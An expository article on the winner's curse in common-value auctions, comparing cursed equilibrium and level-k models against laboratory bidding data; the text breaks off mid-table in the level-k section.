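# The winner's curse under three models of bounded rationality, and the payoffs each infers from the same bids

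## Common-value auctions, the winner's curse and the problem of inferring payoffs

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value when bidding. Drilling rights are the standard example. The oil under a tract of seabed will fetch the same price whoever pumps it, and each company has only its own geologists' estimate of how much is there. Auction theorists call this kind of private, imperfect information about the value a signal. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to him, and nothing the others know would change that value. Someone who buys a painting to hang at home is close to this case, but he may also care about its resale price, and most real auctions mix the two kinds in this way.

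The winner's curse is the tendency of bidders in common-value auctions to bid too much because they overlook what winning reveals about their estimates. If estimates are right on average and the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, the winner has usually overestimated the value. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson demonstrated this in 1983 by auctioning jars of coins and paper clips to MBA students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. Kagel and Levin (2001) recount in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that the students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

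Cursed equilibrium, level-k thinking and quantal response equilibrium each explain bids that lead to the winner's curse. An analyst can also use these three models of imperfect reasoning to infer bidders' payoffs from their bids, but the inferred payoffs differ between models.

### Oil leases

The idea came from three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who published an article on competitive bidding in high-risk situations in 1971. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their claim that offshore leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. Their explanation, which *On Competitive Bidding* quotes and supports with a formal model, was that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". If a company's estimates are correct on average over all the tracts it bids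 for, they will still be too high on average for the tracts it wins. Winning against more rivals suggests a larger overestimate, and the engineers wrote that a company should feel "Ill" after winning against 50 others.

Thaler notes that in the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps show that the companies' estimates or strategies differed widely, but they don't show that anyone bid irrationally.

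Later studies of the returns did not settle the matter. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using a lower discount rate and other assumptions about oil prices, found that the companies had made money overall. They also found that 12 of 18 large bidders would have made more by scaling all their bids down, with a median best multiplier of 0.68. Tracts that attracted seven or more bidders did lose money, which is consistent with the curse, but Hendricks and his colleagues preferred another explanation, that because most tracts drew fewer than six bids, companies that had allowed correctly for the usual competition would overbid on unusually crowded tracts. Kagel and Levin add a more cynical possibility, that oil companies complained about a curse to signal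 to each other to bid less. Checking any of these explanations requires knowing what each company believed, which is why economists turned to laboratory experiments.

### Two forces in a bid

In both main forms of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. He pays his own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. With private values, a bidder in a second-price auction does best to bid exactly what the object is worth to him, whatever the others do, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he wins.

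With common values, a bidder has to estimate the object's value conditional on winning. Let r(x) be the expected value of the object given only his own signal x, and let v(x,y) be its expected value given x and the highest signal y among his rivals. A naive bidder values the object at r(x), while a careful bidder infers something about y from winning and lowers his estimate accordingly, a correction called the value adjustment.

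First-price auctions also involve a bidding trade-off, since a higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit from each win. Thaler points out that more competition gives a bidder reasons both to raise and to lower his bid. With many rivals he must bid higher to have much chance of winning, but if he wins he is more likely to have overestimated the value.

The benchmark for a correct balance is the risk-neutral Bayesian Nash equilibrium, "equilibrium" for short. In it, every bidder cares only about expected money, holds correct beliefs about how the others bid, and chooses the best response to their bidding. Overbidding means bidding above the equilibrium bid. Robert Wilson derived the first such equilibrium for first-price common-value auctions in 1977, and Milgrom and Weber generalised it in 1982.

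### The Kagel–Levin auction

Kagel and Levin designed an auction in which the experimenter knows the value and controls how uncertain the bidders are about it. The experimenter picks a value s at random from a wide range and gives each of N bidders a signal drawn uniformly from an interval centred on s with width a. (Kagel and Levin write ε for half this width.) The winner earns s minus the price. Away from the ends of the range, a signal is as likely to be too high as too low, so r(x) = x.

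Under the second-price rule there is an equilibrium in which each bidder bids v(x,x), the expected value on the supposition that the strongest rival holds exactly the same signal. To calculate it, let t be the share of the signal interval that lies below x, so that

t = (x − s + a/2)/a, or equivalently s = x + a/2 − at.

If x is a big overestimate, t is near 1; if x is a big underestimate, t is near 0. With two signals tied at x and no other news, every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely. But the bidder is also supposing that the remaining N−2 signals all lie below x, and the probability of that is t^(N−2). High values of t therefore become more plausible: the density of t is proportional to t^(N−2), and its mean is (N−1)/N. Putting this mean into the expression for s gives

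v(x,x) = x + a/2 − a(N−1)/N = x − a(N−2)/(2N).

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose all rivals bid this way and the highest rival signal is y. When y is below x, the same reasoning gives v(x,y) = x − (x−y)/N − a(N−2)/(2N). The winner pays y − a(N−2)/(2N), so the expected gain is (x−y)(N−1)/N, which is positive. When y is above x, winning would mean paying v(y,y) for an object worth only v(x,y) in expectation. A bid of v(x,x) wins exactly when winning is profitable, so no other bid can do better.

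With N = 6 and a = 24, the value adjustment is 24 × 4/12 = 8, so the equilibrium bid is x − 8. Six signals divide an interval of 24 into seven gaps that average 24/7, or about 3.43, so the two highest signals are on average that far apart. The winner's average profit is five-sixths of this gap, or about 2.86. If all six bidders instead bid their signals, the price would be the second-highest signal, which is on average about 5.14 above the true value, and the winner would lose that amount on average.

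The adjustment is slightly different in a first-price auction. A bidder who wins with the highest of N signals should expect a value of x − a(N−1)/(2(N+1)), and if everyone bids this much, the winner breaks even on average. Kagel and Levin show that the equilibrium bid is lower, at x − a/2 apart from a term that quickly becomes negligible above the bottom of the range. With six bidders and a = 24, about 8.57 of the 12 subtracted adjusts for the expected value and 3.43 reflects the bidding trade-off. The split is 7.2 and 4.8 with four bidders, and 9 and 3 with seven. The total stays at 12, so adding rivals should leave first-price bids almost unchanged.

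### The maximum-value auction

The other auction has only two bidders. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) ran it in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, using the same rules as an earlier experiment by Ivanov, Levin and Niederle. Each bidder independently receives a signal, which is a whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. The object is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders, and the auction is second-price.

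Here v(x,y) is the larger of x and y, so v(x,x) = x, and bidding one's signal is the only symmetric equilibrium. The naive estimate r(x) is higher for signals below 10, because the unknown rival signal may exceed one's own. It is 5 for a signal of 0, about 6.4 for a signal of 5, and 10 for a signal of 10. The value adjustment is therefore large for low signals and zero for a signal of 10.

Bidding below one's signal can only reduce a bidder's expected gain, because it never lowers the price he pays and sometimes loses an object that was available for less than its worth. Bidding above one's signal costs nothing as long as the rival bids his own signal. Suppose a bidder holds 3. Against a rival with 0, 1 or 2, he wins with any bid of 3 or more, pays the rival's signal, and gains 3, 2 or 1. Against a rival with 7, he earns nothing whether he bids 5 and loses or bids 50 and wins an object worth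 7 at a price of 7. His expected gain is 6/11, about 0.55, whether he bids 3 or 3,000. A bid of 1.50 would lose to a rival holding 2 and reduce his expected gain to 5/11.

Every bid at or above the signal is therefore an equally good response to equilibrium play. This no longer holds if the rival overbids too. If a rival with signal 0 bids 5, a bidder with signal 3 who bids 6 will pay 5 for something worth 3. Overbidding is a mistake only to the extent that the rival may overbid too, so the auction does little to discourage it and is a hard test for any theory of errors.

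### What the laboratory bidders did

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, used the first-price version of their design with people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. Bidders began with a cash balance, gained or lost money when they won an auction, and had to stop if the balance went below zero. After every auction they saw all the bids and signals, the true value and the winner's earnings. Kagel and Levin mainly varied the number of bidders.

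| | 3–4 bidders | 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Average profit in equilibrium | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids above the break-even level | 19.0% | 53.9% |
| Auctions won by the highest signal | 75.2% | 62.9% |

The loss in the larger groups is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The stronger evidence of the winner's curse is that bidders earned less than they would have in equilibrium, and that they bid more when they had more rivals, although equilibrium bids hardly change with the number of rivals. Kagel and Levin concluded that experienced bidders were sensitive to the strategic side of the auction but not to the valuation side. In the terms used here, they responded to the bidding trade-off and neglected the value adjustment.

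Beginners did much worse. In the first nine auctions of a related set of experiments, winners lost $2.57 on average, compared with an equilibrium profit of $1.90, and about four in ten participants went bankrupt. A few reckless people cannot account for the result, because 59 percent of all bids were above the break-even level.

The second-price version gives a cleaner test because it has no bidding trade-off that pushes bids up as the number of rivals grows. With a = 24, the equilibrium adjustment rises from 6 with four bidders to about 8.57 with seven, so bids should fall by about 2.57. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995), in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information*, found that bidders did not lower their bids when they faced more rivals.

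In their other 1986 test, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal to all bidders. In equilibrium this raises the seller's revenue, because most bidders learn that the object is worth more than they had allowed for. Revenue in the small groups rose by 38 percent of the predicted amount. In the large groups it fell by $1.79 per auction, against a predicted rise of $1.78. The fall makes sense if the likely winners had been too optimistic and the announcement led them to bid less. Cox, Dinkin and Smith challenged this part of the study in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1999). Kagel and Levin accept that their benchmark for this test was wrong, but say the correct one predicts a larger rise in revenue, which would widen the gap between prediction and result.

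### Two definitions of the curse

Whether the small groups suffered from the winner's curse depends on the definition. Under the strict definition, winners must lose money. Lind and Plott describe the curse this way in *The Winner's Curse*, and it fits Kagel and Levin's own summary, "you win, you lose money, and you curse". Under the broad definition, the curse is overbidding because one neglects what winning reveals about the item's value, whether or not a loss follows. Thaler allows both, counting a winner who makes a profit as cursed if the profit is less than he expected when he bid.

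In the second-price example with N = 6 and a = 24, if every bidder subtracts the same amount from his signal, winners lose money on average when that amount is below 5.14, and they earn less than in equilibrium whenever it is below 8. A group that subtracts 6 therefore has the curse only in the broad sense. The broad sense is more useful for comparing theories of error because it measures the mistake rather than its effect on the winner's profit, and "winner's curse" has that sense from here on. Kagel and Levin warn that many theorists instead use the phrase for the size of the value adjustment itself, even where every bidder makes the adjustment perfectly.

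### From bids back to payoffs

So far the payoffs have been known and the task has been to explain the bids. Often an analyst instead sees the bids and wants to infer the payoffs, meaning what the object was worth to the bidder, how he felt about risk, and whether he enjoyed winning for its own sake. This is straightforward in a second-price auction with private values, because a bidder who makes no mistakes bids his value. The analyst can therefore read the value off the bid without knowing what the bidder thought about the other bidders.

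In a common-value auction, a single bid can fit several explanations equally well. Suppose a bidder in the second-price example has the signal 100 and bids 97, when the equilibrium bid is 92. He may value winning itself as well as the money. If every bidder gets an extra 5 from winning, the equilibrium bid for a signal x becomes x − 3, which is 97 here. He may instead care only about money but wrongly believe that he learns little about his estimate from beating five rivals, so he subtracts 3 instead of 8. Or he may care only about money and have correct beliefs, but have made a mistake in choosing his bid.

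More data can eliminate some of these explanations. If winning were worth an extra 5, second-price bids would rise by the same amount in small and large groups, so they should still fall as rivals are added. In the experiments, bids did not fall. More data cannot eliminate every explanation, because a more complicated payoff, such as one that changes with the number of rivals, would fit the new data too. Payoffs are harder to infer from the maximum-value auction. Against a rival who bids his signal, a bidder with signal 3 is indifferent among all bids from 3 upwards, so the analyst learns almost nothing from a bid of 9 about how much the bidder wanted the object.

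Economists have already had this argument over Kagel and Levin's own data. Hansen and Lott proposed in 1991 that the overbidding was a rational response to limited liability. Participants could not lose more than their cash balances, so part of any large loss fell on the experimenter, and the payoffs were not quite what the instructions implied. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations in which a balance of $4.50, which 48 of 50 bidders always had, was enough to make deviating from the equilibrium bid unprofitable. They also noted that limited liability should encourage overbidding most when there are few rivals, but the opposite happened. Lind and Plott then largely reproduced the losses in auctions where participants had a steady income from other concurrent auctions and agreed to work off any remaining debt. The reply to Hansen and Lott is convincing, but showing that bidders were making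 a mistake required new experiments with control over the payoffs.

A bid depends on payoffs, beliefs and errors, so an analyst can infer payoffs from bids only after assuming something about the other two. Under equilibrium, which assumes correct beliefs and no errors, any overbid must reflect the bidder's payoffs. Each of the three models changes these assumptions. In cursed equilibrium, bidders underestimate the connection between rivals' bids and rivals' signals. In level-k thinking, they respond to a simplified picture of the rival. In quantal response equilibrium, they understand how the others behave but choose with random error, making mistakes less often when the loss in payoff is larger.

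## Cursed equilibrium: neglecting what other bids reveal

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) turned the informal story of the winner's curse into a model that applies to any game in which players hold private information. A cursed bidder knows how often his rivals make each bid, so he can correctly calculate his chance of winning with any bid. But he underestimates how closely those bids follow the rivals' signals, so he doesn't fully realise that rivals who bid low do so because their signals are low.

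To state this exactly, let σ(b|y) be the probability that the rivals make the bids b when their signals are y. Let σ̄(b) be the average of that probability over all the signals they might have, given the bidder's own signal. The bidder chooses his best response to the belief that rivals with signals y bid b with probability

χσ̄(b) + (1−χ)σ(b|y),

where cursedness, χ, is a number from 0 to 1. At χ = 0 his beliefs are correct and the model is the same as ordinary equilibrium. At χ = 1 he is "fully cursed" and thinks that rivals' bids have nothing to do with their signals. Averaging the belief over the rivals' signals gives σ̄(b) whatever χ is, which is why even a fully cursed bidder predicts the distribution of bids correctly. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every bidder responds in this way to the actual bidding of the others, who are equally cursed.

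### A used car for $1,000

Eyster and Rabin illustrate the model with a buyer who can buy a used car for a fixed price of $1,000. Half of the cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The other half are good, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which kind he has. The two announce at the same time whether they want to trade, and the sale goes through if both do.

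The seller wants to trade only if the car is a lemon, so a buyer who thinks this through refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers agree half the time, but thinks that the owner of a good car is as likely to agree as the owner of a lemon. A buyer with cursedness χ thinks that the owner of a good car agrees with probability χ/2 and the owner of a lemon with probability 1 − χ/2. Since both kinds of car are equally common, he believes that a car on offer is good with probability χ/2 and worth 1,500χ dollars on average. He buys if this is more than $1,000, which happens when χ is above 2/3, and when he does, he always gets a lemon.

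### The cursed bid

Eyster and Rabin prove that a χ-cursed equilibrium is the same as an ordinary equilibrium of a game with altered payoffs, in which each player receives 1−χ times his actual payoff plus χ times the payoff he would expect from his own information alone. In a common-value auction, a bidder with signal x therefore acts as if the object's expected value, when the highest rival signal is y, were

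(1−χ)v(x,y) + χr(x).

The second term does not depend on anyone else's signal, so the bidder treats a common-value object as though part of its value were private to him. An analyst who saw only his bids could not tell him apart from an unbiased bidder whose value really was partly private.

Under the second-price rule, the equilibrium bid follows by the same argument as before, with the altered value in place of v(x,y):

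b(x) = (1−χ)v(x,x) + χr(x).

If all rivals bid this way, the bidder thinks he gains (1−χ)[v(x,y) − v(y,y)] + χ[r(x) − r(y)] by winning. Both bracketed terms are positive when y is below x and negative when y is above x, so he sees no reason to change his bid.

In the second-price version of the Kagel–Levin auction, r(x) = x and v(x,x) = x − a(N−2)/(2N), so the cursed bid is

x − (1−χ)a(N−2)/(2N).

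The bidder makes a fraction 1−χ of the correct value adjustment. In the maximum-value auction, r(x) works out as 5 + x(x+1)/22, and the cursed bid is

(1−χ)x + χ[5 + x(x+1)/22].

A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 0 bids 5, and one with a signal of 3 bids about 5.55. When two fully cursed bidders compete, the winner on average pays 5.91 for an object worth 6.82, and so still makes about 0.91 per auction, compared with 3.64 in equilibrium.

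### How many bidders it takes to lose money

With N = 6 and a = 24, the cursed bid is x − 8(1−χ). A fully cursed group bids its signals and loses about 5.14 per win, as naive bidders do. Partly cursed bidders pay 8(1−χ) less, so the winner's average profit is 8(1−χ) − 5.14, and he breaks even at a χ of about 0.36. For any number of bidders, the break-even point is

χ = 2(N−1)/((N+1)(N−2)).

The width a cancels out, because it scales the bidders' errors and the adjustment equally.

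| Bidders | χ above which winners lose money on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (they never do) |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

Cursed bidders can therefore lose money on average only if there are at least four of them. Eyster and Rabin prove this for any second-price auction in which the estimates r(x) have a symmetric distribution. With three fully cursed bidders, the price is the middle estimate, which equals the object's value on average. With two, it is the lower estimate. When bidders are partially cursed, the price is a weighted average of the fully cursed price and the equilibrium price. Equilibrium bidders never lose on average, so the average price cannot exceed the object's average value for any χ. Eyster and Rabin also prove, under mild conditions, that even slightly cursed bidders lose money on average when there are enough of them.

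These results concern the winner's curse in the strict sense, the sense Eyster and Rabin use. Three bidders are enough to produce it in the broad sense. With a = 24, three fully cursed bidders make nothing on average, while the winner would make 4 in equilibrium.

In a first-price auction, a cursed bidder still responds to the bidding trade-off. Apart from the same negligible term as in equilibrium, he bids

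x − a/2 + χa(N−2)/(2N).

With six bidders and a = 24, a fully cursed bidder subtracts 4 from his signal instead of the equilibrium 12. Cursed bids rise as rivals are added, while equilibrium bids do not change. At χ = 0.5, bids go from x − 9 with four bidders to about x − 7.7 with seven. Kagel and Levin observed this pattern in 1986, and the model reproduces it without assuming that χ changes with group size. The second-price experiments of Kagel, Levin and Harstad are harder to fit with partial cursedness. Going from four to seven bidders should have lowered bids by 2.57(1−χ), but bids did not fall, which points to a χ of about 1.

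### When cursed bidders bid too little

Cursedness changes a second-price bid by χ[r(x) − v(x,x)], which can be negative. A bidder with a very high signal should raise his estimate if he learns that a rival's signal is just as high, and he bids too little if he neglects this. For example, Christopher Avery and John Kagel ran a second-price auction with two bidders, whose signals were each uniform between 1 and 4. The object was worth the sum of the two signals to both of them. Equilibrium bids are 2x. A fully cursed bidder adds the average rival signal to his own and bids x + 2.5, which is too much if his signal is below 2.5 and too little if it is above. If the object is worth the lower of two signals, cursed bidders underbid at every signal above zero, and the seller earns less than in equilibrium.

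A 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman was a good test of this prediction outside auctions. A buyer makes one offer for a company whose owner knows its value and accepts any offer above it. The company is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. By changing the range of possible values, Holt and Sherman could make the fully cursed offer higher than the best offer, equal to it, or lower. When the best offer was 3 and the fully cursed offer was 3.56, people offered 3.78 on average. When the best offer was 1 and the fully cursed offer was 0.81, they offered 0.74. When both were 2, they offered 2.03. A general taste for buying companies could explain the high offers but not the low ones. In both cases where the fully cursed offer differed from the best offer, the average offer was further from the best offer than full cursedness predicts, so something besides cursedness probably affected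 the offers.

### Private values

With private values, v(x,x) equals r(x), so χ drops out of the bid. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that cursed and ordinary equilibrium coincide whenever no player could learn anything about his own expected payoff from the others' information. A bidder who knows how often his rivals make each bid is not harmed by misunderstanding why they make it, if their reasons don't affect his own payoff.

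Laboratory bidders overbid in first-price private-value auctions, and cursedness cannot account for any of that overbidding. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, make this a main argument for a level-k model. If whatever causes this overbidding also raises bids in first-price common-value auctions, an analyst who attributes all the overbidding there to cursedness will overestimate χ.

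### Estimates of χ

Eyster and Rabin estimated χ by finding the cursed equilibrium closest to the bids in Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions. They report the results by number of bidders and by width of the signal interval, but not by the bidders' experience. The average χ is 0.51 with four bidders, 0.41 with five, 0.64 with six and 0.54 with seven. It shows no upward trend, which supports the idea that a constant χ can explain why profits fall in larger groups.

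With three bidders the average estimate is 1.63, but a weight on a belief cannot exceed 1. Overbidding from another cause would raise the estimate in this way. With three bidders and a = 36, a fully cursed bidder overbids by only 6, and the estimate of 1.59 corresponds to overbidding by about 9.5. Each extra dollar of overbidding adds about 0.17 to the estimate with three bidders and less than half as much with seven. Evidence from private-value auctions makes such extra overbidding likely, so the estimates for larger groups may also be somewhat too high.

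In the Avery–Kagel data, Eyster and Rabin estimated χ at 1.48 for the inexperienced group, which had already played seven practice auctions, and at 0.63 for people who had played 25 auctions (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.67). Many of the inexperienced group's bids exceeded the highest value the object could have given their signals, which no χ between 0 and 1 can produce. Experienced bidders mostly avoided this mistake but still bid too much on low signals and too little on high ones.

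This auction also rules out some other explanations. Bidding 2x is a best response whatever the rival's signal, so risk aversion has no effect on equilibrium bids. Overconfidence cannot matter either, because each bidder knows his own half of the value for certain. Eyster and Rabin concede that a habit of bidding near the middle of the possible range would produce much the same pattern, but they argue that it could not explain most other common-value experiments, where people bid too much at all signal levels.

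Individual estimates of χ fit the model much less well, since it requires χ to lie between 0 and 1. Only 4 of the 23 inexperienced bidders have estimates in that range. Two others have estimates of 666 and 820, with standard errors in the hundreds of thousands, because their bids contain almost no information about χ. Among the experienced bidders, 8 of 14 have estimates in the range, and one of the other six consistently bid more than the object could be worth. Cursed equilibrium therefore describes about half of the experienced bidders reasonably well and most of the inexperienced bidders poorly, even though the inexperienced bidders deviated further in the direction it predicts.

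Eyster and Rabin's broadest empirical claim is that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than equilibrium in every experiment they analysed, except one with a three-person jury that had to be unanimous. The experiments include other jury votes and a market where sellers could hide the quality of their goods. The claim shows that people make the same kind of mistake across these games, but not that one value of χ describes them all, because a wide range of values can fit better than equilibrium. In the Kagel–Levin auctions, the predicted bid is a straight-line function of χ, so the squared error is a parabola, and every value between 0 and twice the best estimate fits better than 0. The smallest estimate there is 0.38, so any χ up to about 0.76 fits better than equilibrium. In the market with hidden quality, a χ of 0.4 fits no better than 0, which Eyster and Rabin call a statistical tie.

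### Why would anyone be partly cursed?

Eyster and Rabin offer a learning story for full cursedness. Suppose each new generation of bidders can look up the bids in earlier auctions but not the bidders' signals or what the objects turned out to be worth. They could learn the distribution of bids accurately but nothing about why people bid as they did. Eyster and Rabin doubt that any similar story leads to exactly their version of partial cursedness. Crawford and Iriberri object more sharply that a bidder who realises bids may be related to signals has no obvious reason to take only part of that relationship into account.

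Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, add that partial cursedness is a strange description of anyone's thinking. Taken literally, it means that a bidder works out how his rivals' bids depend on their signals and then ignores part of the answer. They prefer to interpret χ as the degree to which a bidder relies too heavily on his own information when valuing the object. This interpretation leaves the formulas unchanged and does not require the bidder to hold a peculiar belief about his rivals. They report that a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, in which people bid against computers that copied their own earlier bids, also counts against the literal interpretation.

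The Avery–Kagel estimates are evidence against treating χ as the share of the population that is fully cursed, with everyone else not cursed at all. Seven of the 14 experienced bidders have estimates between 0.24 and 0.78 that are more than two standard errors from both 0 and 1. Unless those bidders switched between the two ways of thinking from one auction to the next, they were partially cursed.

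A related objection is that the model gives bidders an expert's knowledge of the bid distribution but a beginner's error. Bidders with enough experience to know how often each bid occurs should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Drew Fudenberg has argued that cursedness is not an equilibrium phenomenon because it usually declines with experience. Cohen and Li respond by dropping the equilibrium assumption and keeping the error. In their version, a player may hold any forecast of the others' play, as long as the others' actions are also cursed responses to some forecast of the same kind. They find that the typical mistakes in the company-buying game, the Avery–Kagel auctions and some betting games follow without equilibrium, although these experiments cannot show which version is correct. This weakens the objection to the error, but the bid formulas and the estimates of χ above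 still depend on the equilibrium assumption.

### How the game is written down

Cursed players neglect only information that the game lists as a player's private type. Eyster and Rabin point out that the random draw of the state can be replaced with a fictitious player who chooses the state and whose choice the others partly observe. The game is the same in substance, but the players no longer have types, so the model no longer predicts that they neglect any information.

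The model's predictions also depend on how the actions are described. In the Kagel–Levin auction, suppose each bidder submits a discount from his signal instead of a bid. In equilibrium everyone with a signal away from the ends of the range submits the same discount, 8 in the six-bidder example. Discounts are then unrelated to signals, so a cursed bidder's belief about them is correct, and the model predicts no winner's curse for any χ. Economists can reasonably argue that the model should use bids because bidders submit bids, but this is a convention about how to apply the model, and an analyst who estimates χ has to adopt it before looking at the data.

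### Learning from what others have already done

The original model also ignores the order of moves. Suppose the seller in the used-car example must announce his decision first, and the buyer hears that he wants to sell. Most people would then find it easier to become suspicious, but cursed equilibrium still predicts that a sufficiently cursed buyer will accept. Eyster and Rabin thought this prediction implausible.

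Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, changed the model so that players learn from events they have observed but neglect what hypothetical events would reveal. At each decision, the player knows how often each action occurs given what has happened so far, but treats the remaining actions as unrelated to the others' information. A buyer who has heard the seller's announcement infers that the car is a lemon and refuses. If both announce at once, he makes the same mistake as before. The new model's predictions are also the same whether chance or a fictitious player chooses the state, though they still depend on how one labels the actions.

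Fong, Lin and Palfrey developed a different extension at about the same time. As Cohen and Li describe it, players at each stage treat the others' actions as unrelated to their types with probability χ, and so update their beliefs too slowly. In a trading game similar to the used-car example, their extension predicts the same behaviour whether the players move together or in turn.

Experiments support the distinction between observed and hypothetical events. Esponda and Vespa had people vote in a group with two computers that knew the right answer, under rules that made a person's vote count only when one particular answer was correct. When everyone voted at once, 22 percent of people voted for that answer, compared with 76 percent when people saw the computers' votes first. In an auction experiment by Moser, bidders learned whether they had outbid their rival and could then revise their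 bids. Ordinary and cursed equilibrium both predict no revision. People raised about four-fifths of their bids after learning that they had not outbid the rival, and lowered between 42 and 90 percent of them, depending on their signals, after learning that they had. Cohen and Li's model predicts revisions in both directions, but these experiments came before the model, so they support it less strongly than a successful new prediction would.

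Cohen and Li make one new prediction, about an auction in which the price rises and bidders can't see one another drop out. Ordinary and cursed equilibrium both predict the same bids as in a sealed second-price auction. In Cohen and Li's model, a bidder who is still in as the price rises learns that at least one rival has a fairly high signal and raises his estimate of the item's value, but he neglects what winning would reveal about his rivals' signals. In the six-bidder Kagel–Levin auction with a = 24, a fully cursed bidder would stay in until the price was about 1.71 above his signal, but would bid exactly his signal in the sealed auction. Cohen and Li described this prediction as untested.

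## Level-k thinking: best replies to a simplified rival

A cursed bidder knows how often his rivals make each bid. Someone bidding for the first time cannot know this, and level-k thinking models what he might do instead. An L1 bidder imagines rivals who bid without strategy, called L0, and chooses the best reply to them. An L2 bidder chooses the best reply to L1 bidders. Both understand the rules and calculate correctly, and their only mistake is in their beliefs about the other players. Experience can correct those beliefs, so economists use the model mainly for people's first attempts at a game.

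Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed the level-k model in the mid-1990s. *Step-Level Reasoning and Bidding in Auctions* (Gneezy, 2005) illustrates it with Nagel's "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If L0 picks at random, the average is 50, so L1 picks 33.3. L2 expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but most people's choices look like one, two or three steps of this reasoning.

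In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, each type above L0 thinks it faces a mixture of all the lower types. It knows their relative numbers but assumes that nobody else reasons as far as it does. L2 therefore expects both L0 and L1 players, whereas a level-k L2 expects only L1. The number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean usually estimated between 1 and 2. If the mean is 1.5, there are three L1 players for every two L0 players, so L2 expects an average of 40 in the beauty contest and picks 26.7. L1 behaves the same way in both models.

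Crawford and Iriberri applied level-k to auctions with two versions of L0. A random L0 is equally likely to make any bid in the feasible range, whatever his signal. A truthful L0 bids r(x), the value his own signal suggests. Higher types are named after the L0 they build on, so a "random L1" best-replies to a random L0 but does not bid randomly himself. The model does not need many real bidders to be L0, since L0 matters mainly as L1's belief about his rivals.

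### Second-price bids

Random L1 thinks that his rivals' bids are unrelated to their signals. He therefore infers nothing about the object's value from winning, and expects it to be worth r(x) whatever the highest rival bid is. He wants to win whenever that bid is below r(x), so he bids r(x). A fully cursed bidder bids the same amount, although he, unlike random L1, is right about how often each bid occurs. That difference does not change the best bid, because in a second-price auction a bidder who knows what winning is worth to him does not need to know how likely he is to win.

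The two types expect different losses from the same mistake. In the Kagel–Levin auction with six bidders and a = 24, if each considers bidding 2 more than his signal, Random L1 expects rival bids to be spread over a wide range and calculates an average loss of about 0.016. A fully cursed bidder knows that many rival bids lie close to his own signal and calculates an average loss of about 0.083. An analyst can use this difference to tell the types apart only by assuming that bidders make a mistake less often when they expect it to cost more.

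L2 knows that L1's bids rise with his signal, so he does learn something from winning. Like an equilibrium bidder, he bids the object's expected value on the supposition that he only just wins. But L2 expects rivals to bid their signals, so if he bids b, he only just wins when the strongest rival's signal is b. His bid therefore solves

b = v(x,b) = x − (x−b)/N − a(N−2)/(2N),

which gives

b = x − (a/2)(N−2)/(N−1).

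With N = 6 and a = 24, random L1 bids x, random L2 bids x − 9.6, and the equilibrium bid is x − 8.

L2 underbids because L1 overbids. To beat five people who bid their full signals, L2 needs a signal far above all of theirs, so his estimate is probably much too high when he wins. The more aggressively he thinks the others bid, the larger the overestimate that winning implies, and the less he should bid. Against these rivals, L2 wins fewer than one auction in a hundred. Bidding the equilibrium x − 8 instead would cost him only about half a cent per auction on average, so a small error could easily hide the difference between L2 and equilibrium bidding.

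A bidder who reasons one step further makes the opposite mistake. He expects rivals to subtract 9.6 from their signals, so he thinks the object will sell for a low price and is worth winning even against someone with a much higher signal than his own. Crawford and Iriberri have no closed formula for this bid, but solving their condition numerically gives about x + 8.5, well above the fully cursed bid. More steps of reasoning don't necessarily bring a bidder closer to equilibrium.

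Truthful L0 bids r(x), just as random L1 does, so truthful L1 makes the same second-price bids as random L2. An observer who sees a bid of x − 9.6 cannot tell whether the bidder is a truthful L1 or a random L2.

L1 and L2 differ more clearly in how they respond to the number of bidders. When the group grows from four to seven, random L1 still bids his signal, while random L2 subtracts 10 from his signal instead of 8. Second-price bids in the laboratory did not fall as groups grew, which fits L1 and counts against a population that is mostly L2.

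In the Avery–Kagel auction, where the object is worth the sum of two signals between 1 and 4, random L1 with signal x bids x + 2.5. L2 with signal x expects that if he beats a rival with signal y, he will win an object worth x + y and pay y + 2.5, for a profit of x − 2.5 whatever y is. He therefore never wants to win if x is below 2.5 and always wants to if it is above. Crawford and Iriberri assign him bids of 3.5 in the first case and 6.5 in the second, the lowest and highest that L1 could make, but any lower bid would do equally well in the first case and any higher bid in the second.

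### The maximum-value auction

Ties between best bids are more common when the object is worth the higher of two signals. Random L1 again bids r(x). Camerer and colleagues calculated the best bids for four levels, and some of them appear here beside the equilibrium bids.

| Signal | Equilibrium | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 to 4.99 | 2.50 | 0 to 2.49 |
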